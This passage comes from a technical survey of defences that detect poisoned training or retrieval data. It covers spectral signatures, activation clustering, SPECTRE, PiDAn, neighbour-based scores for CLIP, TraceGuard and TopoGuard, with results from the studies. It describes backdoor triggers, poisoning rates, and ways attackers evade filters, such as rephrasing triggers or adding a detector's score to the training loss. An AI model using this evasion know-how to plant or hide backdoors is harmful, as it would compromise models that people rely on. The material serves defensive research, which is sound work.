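In the contextual method, scattered noise lies near the origin, but a small tight group has a large embedding norm. Both results hold because they concern different kinds of noise. A scattered point usually has no eigenvector concentrated on it, and the contextual method shrinks its coordinates because the random walk rarely visits it. A tight group has an eigenvector concentrated almost entirely on its few nodes, which gives them large coordinates.

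The embedding norm can show both effects on the two triangles. The sums below include the constant eigenvector and every eigenvector that separates one group from another.

| Noise added | Eigenvectors in the sum | Noise score | Clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point halfway between the triangles | 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| An isolated pair | 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

A filter that removes only high scores would keep the point in the middle, and one that removes only low scores would keep the pair. Removing both high and low scores would catch all three points in this example, but on real data it would also remove more valid examples. If a backdoor's examples form a clump, the filter should remove high scores.

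### A score from electrical resistance

Deshpande and Lather (2026), in *Spectral Properties of the Resistance Laplacian with Applications to Data Clustering*, base a score on effective resistance, which depends on all the paths between two nodes. If R is the table of resistances between all pairs, the resistance Laplacian has the row sums of R on its diagonal, minus R itself. They take the eigenvector w with the largest eigenvalue and score each example as

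s(v) = w_max − |w(v)|,

where w_max is the largest entry. High scores are suspicious, so the score looks for entries near zero.

Deshpande and Lather tested the score by adding three outliers to each of two artificial datasets. In the dataset with two round clusters, the outliers had the three highest scores. In the one with two interlocking crescents, two of the outliers stood out, but the third scored about the same as ordinary points at the edge of the data. Deshpande and Lather present this as a proof of concept and don't yet have a theory for why isolated points should have small entries.

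Their other results suggest that isolated points do not always have small entries. In a ten-node example, the most remote node has the largest entry. In a set of handwritten 3s and 8s, a few remote images have very large entries and most other entries are near zero. Under this score, those remote images would rank as the most normal.

Resistance is also harder to use on large datasets. The table of resistances for a million examples has a trillion entries, and in large graphs plain resistance depends almost entirely on degree, which is why Damrich and colleagues corrected it. *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (2010) proves that in large neighbourhood graphs the closely related commute distance between nodes u and v, suitably scaled, approaches 1/dᵤ + 1/dᵥ, where dᵤ and dᵥ are their degrees. Two nodes of degree 10 are then about 0.2 apart whether they are in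 the same cluster or not.

### What a threshold costs

Cheng and Mishne set their threshold at a quantile, for example by flagging the top 1% of scores. In their artificial tests, they chose this percentage to match the known share of anomalies. A defender has to guess that share. A quantile rule also flags the same number of examples even when the data contain no poison. If the defender flags the top 1% of a million examples and 250 are poisoned, at least 97.5% of the flagged examples are clean.

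A fixed threshold has a similar problem when poison is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 250 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 250 | 999,750 |
| Flagged | about 238 | about 49,988 |

The detector flags about 50,000 examples, and under 0.5% of them are poisoned. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.024%, or one clean example in 4,200.

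Published precision can therefore be misleading. In the network-traffic test, the second version of OutRank found 90% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal records. Because outliers made up 9% of the records, 90% of the flagged records were outliers. With the same two rates and 250 poisoned examples in a million, only about 2% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

A filter with low precision may still stop an attack. The attack that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 poisoned documents. If 100 were also too few here, removing 60% of the poisoned examples would be enough. The detector above would leave only 12 or 13. The defender would lose 5% of the clean data, probably including many rare examples. But an attacker who expected the filter could submit 5,000 poisoned examples, and if the extra ones were equally easy to detect, 250 would get past it.

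The defender could check the examples above the threshold with a second detector instead of deleting them all. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 2,700 examples would remain flagged, and 8% of them would be poisoned. But two detectors that look for unusual examples are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both can wrongly flag the same rare valid examples.

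## What trace does poison leave in the spectrum of learned features?

Another family of detectors searches the learned features of one class at a time for a spectral signature, a direction of unusually large variance caused by a poisoned subgroup. These detectors don't use neighbour lists, and their eigenvectors come from a covariance matrix instead of a graph Laplacian, but the eigenvectors also correspond to a kind of graph.

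Let each row of a matrix M hold one example's feature vector minus the class mean. The covariance matrix is MᵀM/n, and its top eigenvector v is the direction in which the examples vary most. The matrix MMᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of examples. If MᵀMv = s²v, then

MMᵀ(Mv) = M(MᵀMv) = s²(Mv),

so Mv is an eigenvector of MMᵀ with the same eigenvalue. Its entries are the examples' projections onto v. Ranking examples by squared projection is therefore the same as ranking them by their squared entries in an eigenvector of MMᵀ, which serves as the affinity matrix.

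This graph joins every pair of examples. The weight between two examples is positive if they lie in similar directions from the mean and negative if they lie in opposite directions. Unlike Gaussian weights, which never exceed 1, these weights also grow with distance from the mean, so the examples farthest from it have the most influence.

For example, suppose a single feature has the value 0 in three clean examples and 4 in a poisoned one. Subtracting the mean gives −1, −1, −1 and 3. The weight is 1 between any two clean examples and −3 between a clean example and the poisoned one. The top eigenvector is (−1, −1, −1, 3), so the squared scores are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The minority gets the higher score because the mean lies closer to the majority.

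### The spectral-signature algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, take the feature vectors R(x) from a late layer and subtract their mean R̂.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred vectors, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance.
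4. Score each example as ((R(x) − R̂)·v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

The defender has to guess how many examples are poisoned and doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the guess is 250 and there are ten classes, the method discards 3,750 examples, at least 3,500 of them clean.

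Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to the training set under another class's label. In one attack, they labelled planes with a grey pixel as birds. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean images in the target class.

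Before filtering, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger. When 500 training images were poisoned, the filter left at most 7 of them in the data. When 250 were poisoned, it left at most one for 13 of the 18 triggers, but 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the backdoor success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the error rate of a network trained on clean data, even with 57 poisoned images left, so the filter did not have to remove every poisoned image. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

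The largest singular values reveal the poison:

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

After poisoning, the second and third values are close to the clean class's first and second. The poison seems to have added a new direction at the top and moved the others down one place.

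The same calculation on raw pixels failed. A one-pixel trigger changes at most 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, while ordinary differences in colour, lighting and background change nearly all of them. Tran and colleagues also tried turning off the random flips and shifts used in training, so that the trigger stayed in one place, but the signal was still too weak. Training a network on the poisoned data tends to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. The detector therefore works best when the network has learned the backdoor.

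### How far apart must the groups be?

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the score works. Suppose clean features have mean μ_D, poisoned features have mean μ_W, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class. The lemma says that if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the distance from the overall mean along v separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

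The proof first shows that v points roughly from one mean to the other. Write Δ for the difference between the means. The covariance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the two groups. In the direction of Δ, the last term alone contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since v has the largest variance of all directions, its variance must be at least that large. But the variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². Combining the two gives

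(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)),

which is at least about 5σ²/ε when ε is small. The means are therefore at least 2.2σ/√ε apart along v. (Tran and colleagues state a weaker bound here, 2σ²/ε, which is too small for the next step, but their own inequalities give a larger one.)

In the second step, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most a share ε of any group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along v. A threshold can therefore separate the two groups, apart from those shares, if their means are at least 2σ/√ε apart. The overall mean differs slightly from the clean mean, and at about ε = 5% this difference takes up all of the gap beyond 2σ/√ε. Larger rates need a constant larger than 6 in this argument. Near ε = ½ the score can't separate the groups, because both are about equally far from the overall mean.

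| Poisoning rate ε | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |

The required gap grows as 1/√ε because a small group adds little variance unless it is far away. If the poisoning rate drops a hundredfold, the gap must grow tenfold.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distributions, and bell-shaped ones can be separated with a much smaller gap between their means. In the bird and cat experiments, adding the poison moved the mean feature vector by 6.2 for birds and 7.3 for cats. Assuming 500 poisoned images, the gap between the clean and poisoned means was eleven times as large, or 68 and 81. The singular values of the clean classes imply that σ was at least 17 and 14, so the gaps were at most about 4σ and 6σ. The filter removed nearly all the poison, even though the lemma requires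 a gap of 8σ at this poisoning rate.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but looks for two groups instead of one direction. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned network recognises a clean example by the features of its class, but a poisoned example by the trigger and the features of its original class. The two kinds of example should therefore produce different activations in the network's last hidden layer.

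The method reduces the activations of each class to ten coordinates using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. It then splits the class with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centres so as to minimise the squared distances from the points to their nearest centre. Because 2-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, the defender needs a way to tell whether one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three:

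- Retrain without one group and let the new network classify it. If most of the group gets some other label, it is probably poisoned.
- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70% to 30%, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85% to 15%.
- Measure how well two groups fit the data with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. Scores above 0.10 to 0.15 suggest poison.

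Retraining was the most reliable in their tests, but it costs a full training run for each group.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, Chen and colleagues' clustering put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when they clustered raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to see whether the clustering would split it by digit. It still separated the poison almost perfectly, perhaps because the network had never had to tell those three digits apart.

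These rates are high, and 2-means has trouble separating small groups for the same reason the spectral signature does. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the gap between the clean and poisoned means, splitting off the poison reduces the average squared distance to the centres by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Cutting a Gaussian clean class in half across its widest direction, where its standard deviation is σ, reduces it by about 0.64σ². Splitting off the poison therefore gives the larger reduction only if the gap exceeds about 3.7σ at a 5% poisoning rate, or 8σ at 1%.

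### Rescaling the clean variation

Even a well-separated poisoned group may not stand out along the top direction if clean examples vary more in a direction other than the one that separates the group. Suppose clean features have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and 2% of the examples are poisoned and sit 10 units higher. The poison raises the vertical variance only to about 3, so the top direction is still horizontal and the spectral signature does not reveal the poison, although it lies ten vertical standard deviations from the clean mean.

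*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the horizontal variance becomes 1 and the vertical variance stays near 3, so the top direction points to the poison. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone, because using the covariance of the whole class would make both variances 1 and no direction would stand out.

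The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that are too extreme for a Gaussian distribution and recalculates the covariance. The estimate is guaranteed to be accurate if the clean features are Gaussian and there are enough clean examples. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of features, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class for 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first projects the features onto their top k directions.

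The final score is a compromise between an example's squared length and its squared projection onto the top direction. If h is the whitened feature vector and Σ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, the score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. At α = 0 the score is the average squared coordinate, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. To choose k, they try many values and keep the one with the highest average score. They find the target class the same way, and this method identified it correctly in every attack that had a success rate above 33%.

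SPECTRE was tested on CIFAR-10, mostly with images of trucks labelled "deer". Some attacks split the poisoned images into groups, each with a different trigger, to spread the signal over several directions. These attacks then used all the triggers together at test time. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Spectral signature | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
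|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels, one per group | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Corner patches, clean-label | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

SPECTRE removed enough poison to disable the backdoor in all five attacks. When 125 images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, spectral-signature filtering removed only clean images, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Of 125 images poisoned with two periodic patterns, SPECTRE's robust whitening removed 124, while whitening with the ordinary covariance removed none.

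The spectral signature did much worse here than in the tests by Tran and colleagues, partly because results depend on the classes involved. In nine other pairs of classes, each with 500 images poisoned by a one-pixel attack, it removed between 195 and 491 of them. SPECTRE did better in all nine, though it failed against some three-pixel attacks. Hayase and colleagues gave every method the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess.

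### Removing the leading directions

PiDAn also assumes that the poison hides behind stronger clean variation, but it deletes the leading directions instead of rescaling them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, scale the features to unit length, centre them using a few clean examples, and remove the directions that account for the first 95% of the variance. They then choose one weight per example, collected in a vector a of length 1, to maximise

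aᵀX(I − PPᵀ)Xᵀa,

where the rows of X are the feature vectors and the columns of P are the deleted directions. The solution is the top eigenvector of the matrix of inner products between what remains of the examples. It is a one-dimensional spectral embedding on the dense graph described above, and Wang and colleagues prove that examples with very similar features get nearly equal weights.

PiDAn decides whether a class is poisoned by testing whether two bell curves fit the weights much better than one. If they do, it splits the weights into two groups with 2-means and treats the smaller group as poison. On ImageNet photographs, under three kinds of attack, including a clean-label one, PiDAn found 95% to 97% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the clean ones. On traffic signs it found about 98% but wrongly flagged 12% to 13% of the clean images. Activation clustering found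 71% to 83% of the poisoned images across the two datasets.

The poisoning rates were very high. In the ImageNet tests, 400 poisoned images were mixed with 800 clean ones. When Wang and colleagues added only 5% as many poisoned images as clean ones, the infected class's score fell below their usual threshold. Deleting the leading directions could also remove the evidence if the poison created the top direction, as it seems to have done in the bird and cat classes.

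Wang and colleagues' comparison with the spectral signature is also less clear than it looks, because they let that method remove only 15% of the examples. For a class of 1,200 images that is 180, so even a perfect ranking would have left 220 of the 400 poisoned images behind. The method removed between 0 and 174 poisoned images, depending on the pair of ImageNet classes, so in the best case nearly all the images it removed were poisoned.

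### Recent tests on code models

Studies from 2025 apply these methods to models that read and write computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Python functions. Each poisoned function contained a trigger, such as a line of code that does nothing or a renamed variable, and was paired with the same false summary, which described the function as loading safely from disk. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100% of the test functions with the trigger, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

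Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the spectral signature, varying the number of eigenvectors, the removal rate and the model that supplied the features. The table gives the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, first for the usual version with ten eigenvectors and then for the best version.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
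| Randomly generated from a grammar | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

The good results at 1% poisoning may partly reflect how much data the filter removed. The 28 versions discarded 10% or 15% of the examples at every poisoning rate, so at 1% they removed at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one. The best results also overstate what a defender could expect, because Le and colleagues identified the best version by measuring the attack after retraining, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

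The number of eigenvectors mattered most at the 1% poisoning rate, where attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average with ten or more eigenvectors and 98% with three or fewer. This fits the lemma, since a small group adds little variance and its direction may rank well below the top. The evidence is weak for Le and colleagues' recommendation to use fewer eigenvectors at higher rates, because the average differences were only 6 points at 5% and 2 points at 10%, well within the margins of error.

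Another test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at the 1% poisoning rate. After filtering with 50 eigenvectors, the attack's success rate was 12.5% for the adapted trigger, 50% for the grammar-based one and 100% for the fixed one. These round figures suggest that the test used few examples. The fixed trigger still worked every time even though the filter had removed over 90% of the poison and less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned. A high detection rate therefore doesn't guarantee safety, particularly if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

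Poison without a trigger was harder to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests detection on three models trained to write Python code from descriptions. The poisoned examples kept their original descriptions but replaced secure code with vulnerable code that did the same job. Poisoning rates ranged from 5% to 20%. The table shows F1 scores for detecting the poisoned examples.

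| Method | Best F1 at 5% poisoned | Best F1 at 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Static analysis | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Activation clustering never scored above 0.40 at any poisoning rate. On clean data, one version flagged 61% of the examples. Static analysis, which did best, searches the code for known security flaws and does not use the learned features.

For one of the models, CodeBERT, the spectral signature was worse than guessing. At a 20% poisoning rate, only 3% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have averaged 20%. The choice of features probably contributed to this. Improta took them from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description, but the attacker had changed only the code, so the features came from the clean part of each example.

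Gradients avoid this problem because they depend on both the input and the desired output. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. *GradSentry* (2026) computes this gradient for the output layer of a language model and measures how evenly it spreads over its singular directions. The method assumes that clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already knows, so their gradients concentrate in a few directions, while the model has more than one thing to learn from backdoor examples, so their gradients spread out more. Each example gets its own score, so the method could in principle detect poison too rare to create a direction of large variance in the whole dataset.

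## How well do neighbourhood methods find poison in web-scale and text data?

Covariance-based detectors usually examine one class at a time, but most data collected from the web has no classes. CLIP, a widely used kind of model, learns to match images with their captions. It turns each image and caption into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of a pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by poisoning only 0.01% of the image-caption pairs.

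*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) searches for this kind of poison by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Its methods use the same neighbour lists as a neighbourhood graph, but they are not spectral embeddings because they compute no eigenvectors. The results therefore show how well neighbour lists alone can detect the poison.

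### Scores from neighbour lists

The simplest score is k-dist, the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. It is high for isolated points, but also for every point in a sparse region, so it tends to flag rare valid examples.

The local outlier factor reduces this problem by comparing the spacing around an example with the spacing around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced it as a way to give each example a degree of being an outlier instead of a yes-or-no label. Huang and colleagues use a simplified version:

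SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the example q. The original version replaces k-dist with a smoother average of distances, which requires another round of neighbour lists.

In the earlier example with clusters at 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12 and a noise point at 6, let k = 2. The noise point has a k-dist of 4, and both of its neighbours have a k-dist of 2, so its SLOF is 2. The points at the ends of each cluster get 1.5 and the middle ones 0.5.

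SLOF ignores the dimension of the data. If the distance to the k-th neighbour doubles, the density halves on a line, but in five dimensions it falls to 1/32. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, therefore raise each ratio to a power:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σₒ (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^mₒ,

where mₒ is the local intrinsic dimension around o. They estimate it from how quickly the number of points grows with the radius. If doubling the radius captures four times as many points, the dimension is 2. The correction can change the ranking: a ratio of 2 in a one-dimensional region gives a score of 2, but a ratio of 1.5 in a five-dimensional region gives 7.6. On more than 800 datasets, DAO did better overall than k-dist, SLOF and the original local outlier factor, especially when the dimension varied a lot within a dataset.

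### Backdoors in images with captions

Huang and colleagues used the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. For each attack, they trained two CLIP models from scratch, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with the newer vision transformer (ViT). Most attacks added a trigger to some images and gave them captions naming a banana. The clean-label attack added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. The attacks poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of the pairs, or about 230 to 2,300.

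The table shows the AUC for four of the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50, k-dist | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT, k-dist | ViT, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| Three triggers with several targets | 98.5% | 98.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 96.8% | 97.1% | 69.2% | 71.5% |

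DAO scored almost the same as SLOF with ResNet-50 and up to 4 points lower with the ViT, so correcting for dimension did not help much here. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector that doesn't use neighbour lists, was nearly as good as SLOF with ResNet-50. Cognitive Distillation, designed to find backdoors, reached at least 95% on every other ResNet-50 attack but fell to 49% on clean-label poison.

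The clean-label attack was also much weaker with the ViT, working on 19% of test images compared with 95% for ResNet-50. A backdoor that the model has barely learned may leave little trace in its features, but this can't fully explain SLOF's worse results with the ViT. The blended trigger worked 96% of the time with the ViT, and SLOF still did much worse than with ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to filter the data even if the final model will have a different encoder.

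Even the best of these scores flags mostly clean images. At the threshold that caught 95% of the patch poison with ResNet-50, SLOF flagged 0.25% of the clean images. In a dataset of 2.3 million, that is about 5,700 clean images for 218 poisoned ones. With the ViT, catching 95% of the clean-label poison meant flagging 79% of the clean images.

Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, while Cognitive Distillation needed 11.2 hours on the same hardware. This doesn't include training the model that supplies the features, which takes roughly 100 GPU-hours (about 25 hours on four GPUs). The defender then has to train again on the filtered data.

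### Why sampling matters

Poisoned images that share a trigger tend to be close together in CLIP's feature space. If the full dataset contains 230 of them, the 16 nearest neighbours of each one could all be poisoned, and its k-dist would be small. Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each image only with a random batch of other images and captions.

A batch of 1,024 pairs contains an average of about 100 poisoned pairs at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 0.1 at a rate of 0.01%. At the lower rate, a poisoned pair has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰²³) of being the only one in its batch. A group of poisoned pairs that is dense in the full data therefore looks like isolated points to a defender who sees one batch at a time.

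Huang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and k = 16 for their detection tests. Since 16 is about 0.8% of 2,048, an image's 16th-nearest neighbour in a batch is typically about as far away as its 18,000th-nearest in the full dataset. Sampling has the effect of a very large k, with about a thousandth of the distance calculations. It should make any group that is well under 0.8% of the data look isolated, even if the group is tightly clustered or consists of rare valid images.

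They tested higher rates with the patch trigger:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | k | AUC, k-dist | AUC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 95.4% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 100% | 100% |

At 1% and 5% poisoning, a poisoned image usually shares its batch with more than 16 others, so sampling alone does not explain the results. The poisoned images must also have been less tightly packed than the clean ones. At 10% this was no longer reliably true, and SLOF was only slightly better than guessing. Raising k to 256 fixed the problem, because a batch then contains about 205 poisoned images, too few to fill a list of 256 neighbours.

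A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could start with k = 256, since k-dist, SLOF and DAO gave similar results for k from 16 to 256 when the rate was low. High rates are also expensive for attackers. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would cost about $10, and poisoning 0.1% about $10,000.

They also tried an attack designed to evade SLOF, in which the attacker controlled the training run and added the poisoned images' SLOF scores to the training loss. The AUC rose from 99.9% to 100%. Their explanation is that an image's neighbours change with every batch, so a low score in one batch does not guarantee a low score in the next. They ran only one test, with one trigger, and did not try spreading the poison over many triggers.

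### Removing the outliers and retraining

Huang and colleagues tested whether filtering stops the attacks by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining the ResNet-50 version. This discarded about 230,000 pairs, at least 99% of them clean. The success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks, but was 9.6% for a colour-filter trigger and 15% for the attack with several triggers and targets. Adding a second training objective that uses only the images brought all nine rates down to 0.3% or less.

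Filtering alone changed ImageNet accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. The baseline was only about 17% because the training set was small for CLIP. Some of the discarded pairs were probably useless anyway. Many websites had replaced a missing picture with a notice that the image was no longer available, and the dataset still paired that notice with the original caption. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model lost rare but valid examples.

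The original CC3M data also appears to contain an accidental backdoor. Huang and colleagues noticed similar pictures among the images with the highest DAO scores, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. The dataset contained 798 of these pictures, about 0.03% of the total. A batch of 2,048 images contains fewer than one on average, which explains how hundreds of near-copies could rank as outliers.

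To check whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to that caption. Pasted onto ImageNet photographs, the pattern worked 92% of the time on their own model. A similar pattern worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on CC12M, a larger collection. The same search for a great white shark produced patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches from random pixels.

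### Filtering before the model has learned the poison

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Huang and colleagues' detector on 19 attacks against models that use images and text, with very different results. The detector found 7.4% of the poison on average. For the patch backdoor, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned examples and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than removing examples at random.

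One possible explanation is the choice of features. Huang and colleagues extracted features from a model that had already learned the backdoor, whereas the defender in *TraceGuard* filters the data before training and has only public encoders. An encoder that was not trained on the trigger is unlikely to place the poisoned images close together or far from the clean ones. In a separate test with a public CLIP encoder, Li and colleagues found that neighbourhood density was almost the same for clean and poisoned images in four of five attacks.

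TraceGuard instead looks for disagreement between an example's image and its text. For example, if an attacker pairs a picture of a dog with a caption about bananas, the images most similar to it will mostly have captions about dogs. One feature measures how well an example's text matches the texts of its image neighbours, and another measures how well its image matches the images of its text neighbours. Others measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting it improves the match.

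The feature closest to the contextual method is neighbour disagreement. Let P_x be the transition matrix of a random walk between neighbouring images, and P_y the matrix for neighbouring texts. The score of example i is the length of row i of

P_xP_y − P_yP_x.

This score compares where a walker ends up after an image step and then a text step with where it ends up if the steps are reversed. If every example had just one image neighbour and one text neighbour, the score would be 0 when both routes ended at the same example and √2 otherwise.

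TraceGuard combines its six features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then chooses the size of the suspicious set that gives the highest score. To calculate the score, it takes the amount by which the set's average count exceeds that of the remaining examples, subtracts 2, and multiplies the result by the set's share of the data. A set of 5% with an excess of 3.5 scores 0.075, so it is chosen over a set of 10% with an excess of 2.5, which scores 0.05. A final step can revise the set by looking for unusual phrases that its members share.

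Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 cases. In one text-based attack, however, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a follow-up test, removing all the poison cut that success rate to under 2%.

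TraceGuard's performance also depends on the dataset and the encoder. It found all the poisoned examples in the main test of an attack called BadCLIP++, where they made up about 0.3% of the data. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the poisoning rate, it found none at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. Switching to a different public encoder reduced its recall on the original BadCLIP++ data from 100% to 1%. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of four.

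An attacker who knows the method can sometimes evade it. For a backdoor triggered by text, using two different phrasings reduced recall from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For two other attacks, changing the phrasing did not affect recall. Changing the images as well reduced recall but also made those attacks much weaker.

### A spectral test for retrieved text

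*TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) uses an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian to find planted text, but it examines the documents a language model retrieves when somebody asks a question, not its training data. An attacker may be able to add documents to the collection the model retrieves from, and the attack studied in the paper combines statements that are harmless separately. For example, one document might say that Boeing has facilities in Seattle and another that Seattle is a hub for drug trafficking, which could lead the model to link Boeing to drugs.

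TopoGuard takes six sentences, three from each of two documents, and links each sentence to its four nearest neighbours with edges weighted by cosine similarity. It then finds λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, and gives the set a score of 1 − min(λ₂, 1). As in the example with two triangles, a small λ₂ means the graph has two parts that are weakly connected to each other.

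Suppose sentences from the same document have a similarity of 0.6, and each sentence also has two edges to the other document. If those edges have weight 0.3, λ₂ is 0.67 and the score is 0.33. If they have weight 0.05, λ₂ falls to 0.15 and the score rises to 0.85.

Dahal and Xiong built attacks from two collections of questions that require information from several documents. They replaced one document with another that was on a relevant topic but had little connection to the rest.

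| Method | AUC, HotpotQA | Detected at 1% false positives | AUC, MuSiQue | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ | 93.2% | 26.6% | 80.8% | 5.7% |
| Average similarity of all sentences | 90.4% | 20.1% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| LlamaGuard 2, a content filter | 54.0% | 1.5% | 52.7% | 1.3% |

The eigenvalue improves on a plain average, but the average already captures much of the signal. MuSiQue is harder because its legitimate questions often connect very different topics, so their graphs also have weak links. On HotpotQA, λ₂ detected only 1.3% of attacks when the attacker chose a replacement that closely resembled the legitimate document. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the detector's error rates fall exponentially as the number of sentences grows, but Dahal and Xiong call the bound heuristic.

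### Contextual and directed embeddings

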